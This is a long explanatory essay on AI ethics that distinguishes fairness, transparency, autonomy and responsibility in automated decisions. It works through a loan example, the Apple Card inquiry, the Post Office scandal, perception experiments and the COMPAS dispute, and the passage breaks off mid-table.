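# Separating the Concerns in AI Ethics: Fairness, Transparency, Autonomy and Responsibility

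## Four complaints about one automated decision

AI ethics is the part of applied ethics concerned with how people ought to build, use and regulate AI systems. Much of it concerns automated decision systems, which consist of software that makes or shapes decisions about individuals, together with the people and rules around that software. The examples in Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) range from a restaurant recommendation to a declined credit card, a denial of bail and the allocation of a donor organ. People who object to such systems tend to use one of four words: fairness, transparency, autonomy or responsibility. Scholars disagree about how far these words name separate problems. One invented case is enough to introduce the basic terms and show why many scholars think the problems are separate.

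### The loan

A woman applies through her bank's app for an $8,000 loan to replace her car. The bank declines within seconds. The next screen offers a credit line at nearly twice the interest, with the "accept" button already highlighted. She also qualifies for a cheaper loan secured on savings, but customers can find it only by going through two more menus. She does not yet know that her credit file contains a missed payment by someone else with the same name.

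She can complain that the bank refuses women more often than men. This is a concern about fairness, because the system treats some people worse than others without good reason. Her complaint that nobody will tell her why the bank turned her down is about transparency, which is whether people can find out how and why a decision was made. Her objection to being steered towards the expensive product is about autonomy, a person's effective say over her own life. If the bank dismisses the error she discovers in her file, her complaint is about responsibility, because nobody answers for what the system did or puts it right.

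### From past loans to a refusal

The bank's model is a formula that estimates each applicant's chance of repayment as a score. A learning algorithm set the formula's weights using records of past borrowers. Each record pairs what the bank knew at the time of the application (income, debts, missed payments, years of credit history) with whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The algorithm adjusted the weights until the formula's outputs matched those outcomes as closely as it could.

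The textbook chapter *Classification* defines the ideal score as *r*(*x*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*), the probability of the outcome *Y*, here repayment, among people whose files hold the entries *x*. This is like a table with a row for every possible combination of entries, showing the share of people with those entries who repaid. No bank has enough past borrowers to fill every row, so the algorithm approximates the shares. The applicant's score describes how people with files like hers have behaved, so if her file contains an error, the score is based on the wrong group of people.

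To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to pick a cut-off, or threshold. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, use a simulated bank that earns $300 on each loan a borrower repays and loses $700 on each default. The bank lends to many people who default if its threshold is too low, and turns away many who would have repaid if it is too high. If the score is an accurate probability *p* of repayment, a loan earns 300*p* − 700(1 − *p*) dollars on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.7, so a threshold of 0.7 maximizes expected profit. A bank that wanted to make as many correct decisions as possible would set the threshold at 0.5.

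Suppose the applicant's score is 0.65. The bank that maximises profit refuses her and the bank that maximises correct predictions lends to her, although both use the same model. Their decisions differ because people at the banks made different choices about which mistakes are worse. Suppose also that she would have scored 0.74 without the stray missed payment. Either bank would then have lent to her.

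The app showed her the expensive credit line for a simpler reason. A manager had decided that declined applicants should see it first, and a programmer wrote that rule into the app. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the same textbook, distinguishes rules that people write by hand from rules that a computer learns from data, and points out that many problems commonly blamed on machine learning also arise with ordinary software.

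Several parties are involved in the decision. The developer, often an outside firm, builds the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, here the bank, which also sets the threshold and designs the app. A bank official handles the case and may or may not have the power to override the score. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. A credit bureau supplies the file. In *Ethics of AI*, Buijsman, Klenk and van den Hoven use credit scoring as one of their worked examples. The ethical questions they raise include any bias in the model, how far bank staff rely on the score, and whether the decision subject can contest it.

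### Four versions of the bank

Now change the bank so that it cures three of the complaints and leaves one.

The unfair bank tells every applicant which entries lowered her score. Its app lists all products by price and preselects none, and a named credit manager corrects mistakes and pays for the losses they cause. Yet the bank lends to 60 of every 100 women who would repay a loan, and to 80 of every 100 such men. This gap is a disparity, a measurable difference between groups in outcomes or error rates. The cause might be statistically innocent. Many of the women have thin credit files because the mortgage was in a husband's name. According to the Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI*, an action can be discriminatory solely because of its effect on a protected class of people, even when the evidence behind it is conclusive, well founded and open to scrutiny. A woman who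 thinks the gap is unjust therefore still has a grievance, even if the bank tells her everything about it.

The silent bank lends to creditworthy men and women at the same rate and presents its products neutrally. An independent reviewer with full access to the model checks every disputed refusal, and the bank corrects and compensates for any errors the reviewer finds. But it tells the applicant only that she was declined. This version is the most contestable of the four, because somebody may object that a bank that gives the applicant no reasons does not answer to her, and so responsibility has failed as well. If responsibility means owing reasons to the person affected, the objection is right and the two complaints overlap. The case still separates transparency from the duty to correct errors and compensate for them.

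The steering bank has equal lending rates, gives full reasons and employs the same conscientious credit manager. But after a refusal, its app promotes the costly credit line and makes the secured loan hard to find, for men and women alike. The small print discloses that the bank earns more this way, but that doesn't change how the app presents the two options. According to the Council of Europe, this kind of steering disrespects a person's autonomy because the choice the system favours reflects a third party's interests above her own.

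At the last bank, rates are equal, the app is neutral and the letter clearly explains that a missed payment last March lowered her score from 0.74 to 0.65. She replies that the payment was not hers, but the official cannot change a score. The bank refers her to the developer, the developer refers her to the credit bureau, and the bureau sends her back to the bank.

Something close to this happened to a borrower named Louis Marches, whose story Mason told in *Four Ethical Issues of the Information Age* (1986). Marches paid his Los Angeles mortgage of $196.53 in person every month and had the teller stamp his coupon book. After the bank switched to automated loan processing, it told him he had missed a payment. He showed the stamp, but the teller, the head teller and the branch manager all trusted the computer record over it, and the bank eventually foreclosed. Marches knew exactly why the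 bank was acting against him, so more explanation would not have helped. He needed somebody with the authority and the duty to fix the record. The bank paid for its error only after he sued, in a settlement of $268,000.

In real disputes, people usually raise these complaints together. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination, and also objected that customer service could not explain the "black box" behind the limits and that cardholders had to wait six months before the bank would consider an increase. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) addressed these issues separately. Advertisements had described the card as created by Apple, "not a bank", but Goldman Sachs was responsible for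 the credit decisions. The Department ran a regression analysis on nearly 400,000 New York applications and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It did find failings in transparency and customer service. Goldman Sachs could explain its decision on every complainant when the regulator asked, but the complainants had not known the reasons.

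The real bank is therefore closest to the silent one, but comparing women and men who have equivalent credit records leaves open whether it is fair that women's and men's records differ in the first place. The New York State Department of Financial Services itself noted that women and minorities in the United States still generally qualify for less credit, at higher cost, than white men.

### Testing whether two concerns differ

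Two concerns are distinct if one can be fully met while the other is not. One such case shows that they are not the same concern, but showing that neither is part of the other takes a case in each direction. The four banks provide both cases for every pair of concerns. For example, the unfair bank is transparent but not fair, and the silent bank is the reverse.

Concerns can pass this test and still be closely tied in practice. Müller argues that opacity, where someone does not know how a system works, makes bias worse, and that a political response has to tackle both. This is sensible advice for a regulator, since an inspector who cannot see into a model will have trouble finding out why it disadvantages anyone. But opening the model does not necessarily remove the disadvantage, since the unfair bank has opened its model and still has the gap.

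The test can also distinguish different meanings of the same word. A customer may call it unfair that a bank lets software decide about people at all, however evenly the software treats them. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* treats this as a question of legitimacy, meaning whether an organisation is entitled to exercise this power in this way. Its example is facial analysis, where equalising error rates between racial groups does not address the fear that the authorities will use the technology for oppression.

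A list of distinct concerns can also be incomplete. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) illustrates this with a satire about a company whose algorithm picks out old people with few social ties, whom drones then collect for processing into food. Researchers in the story audit the system to check whether it is fair (free of biases that create discriminatory outcomes), accountable (answerable to the people subject to it) and transparent (open about how and why it reached a decision). They find that it selects 44.6% of white cisgender men and a far smaller share of most other groups. After the engineers add data on 3,000 more people, the rate for white cisgender men stays the same and the rates for all other groups rise, so that every group's rate lies between 41% and 57%. Each victim also receives a list of the variables behind the decision and ten seconds to object, and relatives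 get 30 days to appeal. The three requirements omit autonomy, which the drones plainly violate, but adding it would hardly capture what is wrong with killing people for food.

### Words, concepts and concerns

A word, a concept and a concern are different things. Engineers use the word "autonomy" for a machine that runs without human involvement, and philosophers use it for a person who governs her own life, so one word stands for two concepts. A concern is more specific than a word or a concept, because it is something that may be wrong with a particular system and that somebody could, at least in principle, fix. People can describe the same concern with different words. Mason put the question of who should be held accountable for errors in information under "accuracy", but it would now come under "responsibility".

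Conflation means treating two distinct problems as one, usually because they share a word. A minority of the 26 practitioners interviewed for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) confused fairness with the accuracy of the model. These are different, because a model can predict well overall and still make most of its mistakes about women. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) similarly criticise scholars who equate legitimacy with public acceptance. Customers may be content with how a bank makes decisions about them even if it has no right to decide that way.

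### How the four words became standard

The vocabulary is fairly recent. Mason's four issues in 1986 were privacy, accuracy, property and access. Fairness, accountability and transparency came together in the title of a one-day workshop at a machine learning conference in Montreal in December 2014. The organisers' announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cited a White House report from earlier that year that warned of discrimination and described opaque algorithms as a threat to autonomy. Autonomy was therefore among the concerns from the start, though it was not in the title. The blogger mathbabe, who took part, was delighted that the workshop had happened at all (*Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*, 2014).

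The workshop series grew into a conference. ACM FAccT (2018) announced it for February 2018 in New York, with more than 450 people expected, and its name still contained the three words in 2026. By April 2019 all four concerns appeared together in an official document, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group. Its seven requirements include human agency and oversight, transparency, fairness and accountability, which covers responsibility for AI systems and redress for the people they harm. Many other bodies have issued guidelines in much the same terms, though Buijsman and colleagues point to evidence that they interpret those terms very differently.

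## How separate complaints come to share the same words

People who write guidelines on AI ethics agree much more about words than about what the words require. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of principles and guidelines from companies, governments, professional societies and non-profit organisations, 88% of which came out after 2016. They coded the ethical ideas in each document and grouped the codes under eleven principles, none of which appeared in all 84. Four of the eleven match the loan applicant's complaints.

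| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the ideas grouped under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, communication, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | absence of bias, equality, diversity, accessibility, the chance to challenge a decision, redress |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination, empowerment |

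In the name of transparency, some authors wanted developers to publish source code. Others wanted them to disclose a system's limitations, the evidence for using it, or how much they had invested in AI. Still others wanted explanations in non-technical language. The loan applicant could use a plain explanation, but source code would help her only if she found someone who could read it.

The ideas under fairness are even more varied. One is preventing bias, which is about how the bank treats women compared with men. Another is the right to challenge a decision and obtain redress, which the applicant would want even if the bank treated both sexes alike. The European Commission's guidelines, one of the 84 documents, put redress under accountability instead.

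The guidelines rarely defined responsibility. They variously assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry, and differed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable in the way a person is. In some, responsibility meant settling legal liability in advance, and in others it meant whistleblowing or teaching ethics to science and engineering students. Autonomy could mean freedom of expression, control over one's data, freedom from manipulation, or even the freedom to use a platform of one's choice.

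The grouping is partly the researchers' own work. A committee that demanded redress may never have called it fairness, so the table is not evidence that the committee confused the two. Jobin and colleagues found better evidence when they compared the texts, which differed over what each principle means, why it matters, whom it concerns and how to put it into practice. Transparency may also be popular partly because it is useful. Jobin and colleagues mention the view that it is not an ethical principle in itself but a condition that helps or hinders other principles, which would explain why people with different aims all ask for it.

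### One word in several disciplines

Some of the differences come from professional training. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) compares how lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists use the word "fairness". Even among lawyers, the word has at least two meanings. In anti-discrimination law, a fair lender is one that does not disadvantage people because of characteristics such as sex or race. In the law of due process, which limits how governments may reach decisions about people, fairness means that the person affected can see the data and the reasoning, correct mistakes and argue her case. Much of what other people call transparency or accountability is therefore part of fairness in due process law.

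Philosophers have tied fairness to good character, to duties, to the consequences of actions, and to the rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. Social scientists often look at how a person's position in society shaped her opportunities before she applied for anything. Some also object to treating race as a variable that an analyst can delete or hold constant, because racism affects how institutions collect and classify the rest of the data.

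Mathematicians usually define fairness for a particular task. If two people share a cake by having one cut it and the other choose a piece, the division is envy-free, meaning that neither would rather have the other's share. Engineers dividing a computer network's capacity may call an allocation fair simply because the portions are equal. In machine learning, most definitions require either that a system treats similar individuals similarly or that some statistic, such as an error rate, is the same for different groups. None of these definitions covers whether people have a say in the decision. Mulligan and colleagues cite Lee and Baykal's observation that a mathematically optimal division may be no better than one people have negotiated for themselves.

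One way to find out which idea a speaker has in mind is to ask what she means to rule out. Mulligan and colleagues call this the contrast concept. A regulator who calls the bank fair may be ruling out discrimination, while the applicant who calls it unfair may be objecting to an arbitrary process, so both could be right.

Mulligan and colleagues base their claim that the shared word causes trouble partly on their own experience of workshops and research groups, where they watched people talk past each other, and partly on the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for American courts. They did not count misunderstandings. They also do not expect a standard definition to end the arguments. They describe fairness as essentially contested, meaning that people who understand each other can still disagree about what it requires. For example, two people who both mean equal treatment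 of women and men may disagree about whether a gap in lending rates is unjust, without conflating different meanings of the word.

### "AI" as a label

People use the word "AI" to group problems even more loosely. *The problem of AI ethics* (Evans, 2024) starts from a British scandal that involved no AI. In the late 1990s the Post Office introduced a Fujitsu computer system whose bugs made cash appear to be missing from local branches. The Post Office prosecuted the postmasters for theft, and courts convicted nearly a thousand people over the next 15 years. At least four people killed themselves. Some people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew about the bugs, yet staff testified in court that the system was working correctly.

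Evans points out that nobody responded by calling for "Database Ethics" or a regulator for database languages. People blamed the institutions that refused to admit the bugs and the courts that failed to test the evidence. He thinks "AI ethics" is a mistake for the same reason "Database Ethics" would have been. Companies and governments will use AI for parole, mortgages, school marking, drug discovery and wind turbine design, and each use has its own dangers and needs its own experts. He compares this with cars, where no single law or department deals with crash safety, congestion charges, teenage drink-driving, the treatment of car dealers and the security of oil supplies.

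This is a good argument against treating AI as one problem, but Evans divides the problems by use, and the same concern can arise in many uses. The postmasters were in much the same position as Louis Marches, the borrower whose bank trusted its computer over his stamped coupon book. In both cases the record was wrong and the officials would not correct it. Someone who can design an appeal process for mortgages would have useful advice for the Post Office, even though the two businesses have little else in common.

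*Conceptual Clarity*, from the European research project SHERPA, recommends that policymakers keep the term "AI" where it is useful but name the feature that causes the concern, such as opacity or automation. It gives the example that opacity can hide bias, a link Müller also draws. Such links are one reason the concerns are easy to confuse.

### Why "unfair" became the usual complaint

People could have settled on any of the four words as their general term for what is wrong with automated decisions. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) gives six reasons why they chose fairness, by which he means roughly the absence of disparities between groups. Narayanan is a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* and later moved on from the community of researchers and campaigners around the subject. He presents the six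 reasons as his own broad reading, based mainly on the United States.

He explains why one concern came to dominate, not why people confuse it with others. But dominance probably encourages confusion. If journalists, lawyers and engineers all respond to complaints about bias, people with other complaints have a reason to describe theirs as bias too.

Narayanan says this research interests computer scientists and statisticians because it is mathematically tractable. They can set aside the organisation around the software and work on a clean technical problem. A data scientist can express a gap in lending rates as a number and try to shrink it, but she can't use a formula to decide whether the bank should let software make decisions about people at all. Narayanan cites Selbst and colleagues, who called this habit the "framing trap". Their work supports his description of the research, but the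 claim that tractability attracted people to it is his own.

Narayanan argues that legal scholars had a different reason. American law already forbade discrimination in employment and credit, so automated systems gave them new questions to study under familiar statutes, and gave companies a liability to avoid. It is less clear what a legal scholar would contribute to a general reform of hiring. Narayanan cites no source for this, but it is plausible. For example, when Apple Card customers complained of sex discrimination, New York's regulator could test the complaint against existing law.

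He also cites no study for the claim that discrimination triggers people's moral intuitions more readily than, say, the lack of an appeal. His example is the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, whose figures on racial disparities convinced much of the public while academics argued about whether unequal error rates matter. One example cannot show that discrimination has a stronger effect than other complaints. The Post Office affair became a huge scandal although the postmasters were complaining about false accusations, not disparities between groups. However, it took many years to become one, which fits Narayanan's claim better.

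For civil rights groups and scholars of inequality, algorithms were a way to draw new attention to old problems. Narayanan quotes Abebe and colleagues, who made the same argument in 2020. He adds that bias is easier to measure in one central system than in thousands of separate human decisions. The Apple Card inquiry supports this, since the regulator could compare a single lender's decisions statistically. He also describes, without giving figures, a feedback loop in which news coverage created demand for more investigations and the idea of biased algorithms went from the fringe to near-consensus within a few years.

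Narayanan's most contentious suggestion is that the language of fairness let people advance their values without openly arguing for them. Redistribution is a partisan subject in the United States, and arguments about it are rarely resolved. Presenting it as a technical correction, or as the enforcement of existing law, seemed to avoid the argument. Narayanan cites a 2017 warning by his co-author Barocas that many fairness projects might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people saw this. He also cites Parkhurst on how advocates in general claim to be merely "following the science". Neither source shows that people in this field chose the language of fairness to avoid the argument, and Narayanan acknowledges that they may not have noticed how much their values shaped their technical positions.

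Narayanan gives the most support for his last reason, that companies co-opted the complaint. Fairness threatened them less than demands for systemic reform, so they recast it as "AI ethics" or "responsible AI", with principles so vague that small technical changes could satisfy them. He cites seven works on this, including a survey of guidelines by Jobin and colleagues, which notes that private-sector authors refer to discrimination significantly less than to fairness or bias. He also gives the example of hiring software, which vendors advertise as having passed bias audits, or tests for disparities between groups. As far as he knows, no vendor has let outsiders test its product's validity, that is, whether it predicts job performance. Vendors benefit when employers confuse fairness with validity and take a passed bias audit as proof that the software works.

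But companies are probably not the only source of the vague vocabulary, since they issued 19 of the 84 guidelines and government agencies issued 18.

### Confusion or reasonable inference?

All six reasons concern professionals and organised groups. The people that systems make decisions about may or may not mix the concerns in the same way, and it is easy to wrongly accuse them of it. If the loan applicant receives a clear explanation and says the bank now seems fairer, she has not necessarily mistaken transparency for fairness, because transparency can be evidence of fairness.

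In a hypothetical market of 100 lenders, 50 are fair. Of the fair lenders, 40 explain their refusals, but only 20 of the unfair ones do. A customer who gets an explanation is dealing with one of 60 lenders, 40 of which are fair, so the chance that hers is fair rises from a half to two thirds. If she gets no explanation, she is dealing with one of the other 40 lenders, 10 of which are fair, so the chance falls to a quarter. It makes sense for her to be suspicious of a lender that doesn't explain its refusal, although, like the Apple Card complainants, she may turn out to be wrong.

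The inference depends on fair lenders being more willing than unfair ones to explain. If a law forces all 100 to do so, the customer can no longer infer anything from receiving an explanation, and she has to look at its content. The content may reassure her, for example by showing that the bank relied on her payment record. She may also be using "fair" in the lawyer's sense of due process, in which case giving reasons is part of what she means by fairness and she does not need to infer anything.

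She would be confused if she concluded from the letter that the bank lends to creditworthy women and men at equal rates, since a letter about one refusal contains no information about rates. She would also be confused if an uninformative letter reassured her because it looked like an explanation.

Surveys can be a poor way of detecting this, because their questions may already join the concerns. In *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) surveyed university students in Bangladesh about ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants. One of their research questions is which forms of transparency, customisation or control users expect "to ensure fairness". A student who asks for more transparency in such a survey may want it for fairness, or may just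 want to know how the app works.

Some evidence suggests that people make separate demands. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that people subject to algorithmic decisions wanted help making sense of them, support in contesting them, and an appropriate assignment of responsibility. These demands correspond fairly closely to transparency, procedural protections and responsibility.

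### Experiments on explanations and fairness

Experimenters can vary one property of a decision, keep the others constant and see which of people's judgements change. Much of this work builds on the psychology of justice, which since the 1970s has studied how people judge human decision-makers. Psychologists distinguish distributive justice (whether people get the outcomes they should), procedural justice (how the decision was made), informational justice (whether the explanation is honest and adequate) and interactional justice (whether the decision-maker shows respect). Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) applied these ideas to decisions by algorithms in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*.

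They began with 19 people in a small British city, who thought aloud about fictional cases in which a computer had refused a loan or promotion, raised an insurance premium, frozen a bank account or bumped a passenger off a flight. Some cases came without an explanation. The others had one in one of four styles:

- how much each factor had counted for or against the person;
- how different the facts would have had to be to change the result;
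- a similar case from the past;
- statistics about people in the same demographic groups.

Some participants who could not follow the system's reasoning decided that it must be making things up and was therefore unfair. But participant DR distinguished unfairness from opacity without prompting, calling a decision "not fair at all really" but understandable from the business's point of view. Explanations could also make a decision look worse by revealing something objectionable. The paper's title comes from a participant who objected that a statistic about someone's chances ignored their actual ability.

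Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments. In one, 325 people in five groups of 65 read 12 cases each, and each group saw only one style of explanation or none. The style had little effect on their judgements of justice. In the other, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same unsuccessful applicant, and the style did affect their judgements. Explanations by similar case did worst, especially compared with those that told people what would have changed the result. In one example, an insurer tells a driver named Sarah that a similar customer, Claire, had an accident the following year. Understandably, people think less of a process when they learn that it judges one customer by what happened to another.

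Binns and colleagues also measured how closely the judgements go together, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the cases in exactly the same order and 0 if they show no tendency to rise or fall together. It was 0.69 between the fairness of the process and whether the person deserved the outcome, but only 0.40 between understanding the process and thinking it fair. If people had treated understanding and fairness as the same thing, the second figure would have been much higher. A correlation also doesn't show which judgement influences the other, and people who approve of a decision may be readier to say that they understand it. In early tests, participants tended to treat all the questions about justice as asking whether they agreed with the decision, so Binns and colleagues added a separate question about agreement.

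A later experiment separated the properties more thoroughly. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people that a bank had refused a loan to someone named Kim. Across 24 versions of the story, they varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether a human expert oversaw the system, whether and how Kim could contest the decision, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness, and the chance to contest raised ratings of procedural fairness. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness.

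This suggests that people can tell the properties apart, although the questions made it easier for them, since anyone asked whether Kim received thorough information will give a higher score when Kim has received more. The effects of one property on ratings of another are more informative. In an exploratory analysis, explanations made the process seem more consistent, perhaps because participants reasonably inferred from an explanation of how each factor counts that the bank applies the same criteria to everyone. Participants also rated Kim's voice in the process as low even when Kim could appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated it at −1.84 when there was no way to contest the decision, and at −0.81 and −0.65 with the two forms of appeal.

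People also seem to reason about disparities themselves. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 85 people recruited through a university and data-science groups on LinkedIn. They read about a system that predicts cancer in two groups, Race A and Race B. In one question, a model trained only on Race A is right 88% of the time, a model trained only on Race B is right 78% of the time, and there is three times as much data for Race A. Participants rated the fairness of three combined systems: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% accurate for Race B.

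When the separate models were equally accurate, or the question left their accuracy out, participants preferred equal results. When they could see that the separate models differed in accuracy, they often considered it fairer to preserve the difference. Knowing where a disparity came from therefore changed whether they thought it was unfair. This is a reasonable way for transparency to affect judgements of fairness, since whether a gap is justified depends partly on its cause. Some answers are still puzzling, because anyone who rated 88% and 78% as fairer than 88% for both preferred a system that was worse for Race B and no better for Race A. They may have doubted that the equal results were achieved legitimately. Tong and colleagues also describe the role of training data in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They report that participants especially favoured preserving differences that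 fitted an imbalance in the data, but found disparities less acceptable when they blamed them on imbalanced data collection.

The best evidence of confusion comes from a German study, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024). Its 4,250 participants matched the German population in age, gender and education. They read letters announcing official decisions about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and admission to a university course. Each participant saw letters from either a human official or a fully automated system, with one of four kinds of reason or none. One kind, which Henning and Langenbach called the placebo, said only that the decision followed the "applicable regulations", which is true of any lawful decision. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised fairness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with a letter that gave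 no reason.

| What the letter said | Human official | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| The decision followed the applicable regulations (placebo) | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria for such decisions | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The criteria, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The criteria, and what caused the result in this case | +0.82 | +1.22 |

The larger effects at the bottom of the table seem to reflect reasonable inference. In the daycare case, the fullest letter told the mother that the centres she had chosen had no places left. That is a good reason for refusing her, and someone who learns it should rate the decision more highly. The rise in ratings from the placebo is harder to defend, because the placebo told her nothing about her case. Perhaps a public authority that mentions regulations gives an assurance that it has not acted arbitrarily, which is worth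 something. The placebo did as well as applicant-specific reasons for human decisions about university admission, but made no significant difference for human decisions about refugees.

In the same experiment, fairness ratings varied with autonomy in the engineers' sense. When the letters gave no reason, people rated automated decisions 0.58 points less fair than human ones with the same outcome. When the letters gave reasons specific to the case, the difference shrank to about 0.2 points. People may have taken automation as a sign that nobody had looked at the particular case, and a specific reason may have partly removed that suspicion.

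The way fairness was measured may explain some of these results. Henning and Langenbach asked separately how fair the outcome was and how fairly the applicant was treated, but the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.88, and the researchers averaged the two. Participants may therefore have been reporting general approval or disapproval, much as Binns and colleagues' first participants did.

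*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism that could produce the placebo effect. People with enough time and motivation examine the information they have about a system, while others rely on superficial cues and rules of thumb. Something that looks like a reason could be one of those cues, though Lindermayr and colleagues have not yet tested this. If the effect carries over from public authorities to banks, a lender could expect slightly better fairness ratings by adding a sentence about its "applicable lending policies" to every refusal, without changing the process itself.

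## Fairness: unequal outcomes, invalid predictions and illegitimate power

Fairness ratings record what people think of a decision. It is harder to say whether the decision is in fact unfair, because "unfair" can mean so many things. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky list inaccuracy, bias, disproportion, exploitation and opacity as ways AI can be unfair, and note that inaccuracy and bias each take several forms. They complain that policy documents criticise AI for various kinds of unfairness but give little guidance on how to choose between them.

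### Two meanings of "bias"

Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, follows a 1996 paper by Friedman and Nissenbaum in separating a statistical sense of "bias" from a moral one. In statistics, a bias is a systematic deviation of a sample or an estimate from what it should represent. If researchers pin a survey's sign-up sheet near the top of a noticeboard, tall people will be more likely to sign up and the sample's average height will be too high, but nobody will have suffered an injustice. Bias in the moral sense is unfair discrimination, which means denying people something good, or imposing something bad on them, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

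Moral bias does not require a statistical error. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area sorted pupils into online classes alphabetically by surname. The boards could not hire teachers fast enough, and the classes at the end of the alphabet waited longest. Children whose surnames began with Z, the great majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The boards had made no estimate that could be wrong, but Stinson thinks the delay was unfair because the children lost two weeks of school on the basis of a proxy for their race. She saw the same sorting do no harm at a university exam, where nearly all of the 80 or so students in the room for surnames beginning with Z were Asian but had the same desks and lighting as everyone else. Whether a rule is morally biased therefore depends on what people use it for.

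Statistical bias can also lead to moral bias. Some blood oxygen monitors calibrated for lighter skin often miss dangerously low oxygen levels in patients with dark skin. Engineers who maximise a model's average accuracy can unintentionally produce a similar result, because the average depends mostly on the majority. Stinson adds that finding out whether a bias arose in the data, the design or the use does not settle who is to blame for it.

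People also use "bias" to mean any disparity between groups, even one that is neither a statistical error nor a moral wrong. The most famous dispute about algorithmic fairness was over which disparities matter.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS predicts reoffending for American courts using a questionnaire on topics such as prior arrests, employment, housing and criminal behaviour among friends and family. The questionnaire has no question about race. Each defendant receives a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest). ProPublica obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014, and checked whether police had arrested them again within two years. The table gives the counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), which treated any score of 5 or more as higher risk.

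| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, but did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, but reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, and did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

Four rates summarise each column:

- The base rate is the share of the whole group that reoffends. It was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.
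- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. It was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool nevertheless flags. It was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag. It was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants.

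The 805 Black defendants whom the tool wrongly flagged lower its PPV and raise its FPR. They are 37% of the Black defendants it flagged and 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend.

ProPublica focused on error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had more often failed to flag white defendants. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that flagged defendants reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this predictive parity, or equal positive predictive values (PPVs).

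Other critics of ProPublica examined whether COMPAS scores were calibrated between groups, meaning that the same share of each group reoffends at every score. A 7 would then indicate the same likelihood of reoffending for a Black defendant as for a white one. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp found that COMPAS met this standard and concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. ProPublica agreed that about 60% of flagged defendants in each group had reoffended, but replied that the tool's mistakes still harmed Black defendants much more than white ones.

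Both sides had the basic facts right, although the data contained a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, traced it to how ProPublica applied its two-year cut-off. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the positive predictive values. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

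### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the two sides were asking for things that no tool could deliver together under these conditions. Suppose a group has *N* members and a base rate of *p*, so that *Np* people reoffend and *N*(1 − *p*) do not. The tool flags all the reoffenders except those it misses, which makes *Np*(1 − FNR) correct flags. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, because the PPV is the correct share of all flags. Multiplying these two expressions gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

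FPR = (*p*/(1 − *p*)) × ((1 − PPV)/PPV) × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two groups of 100 people, each with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of reoffenders) | 30 | 12 |
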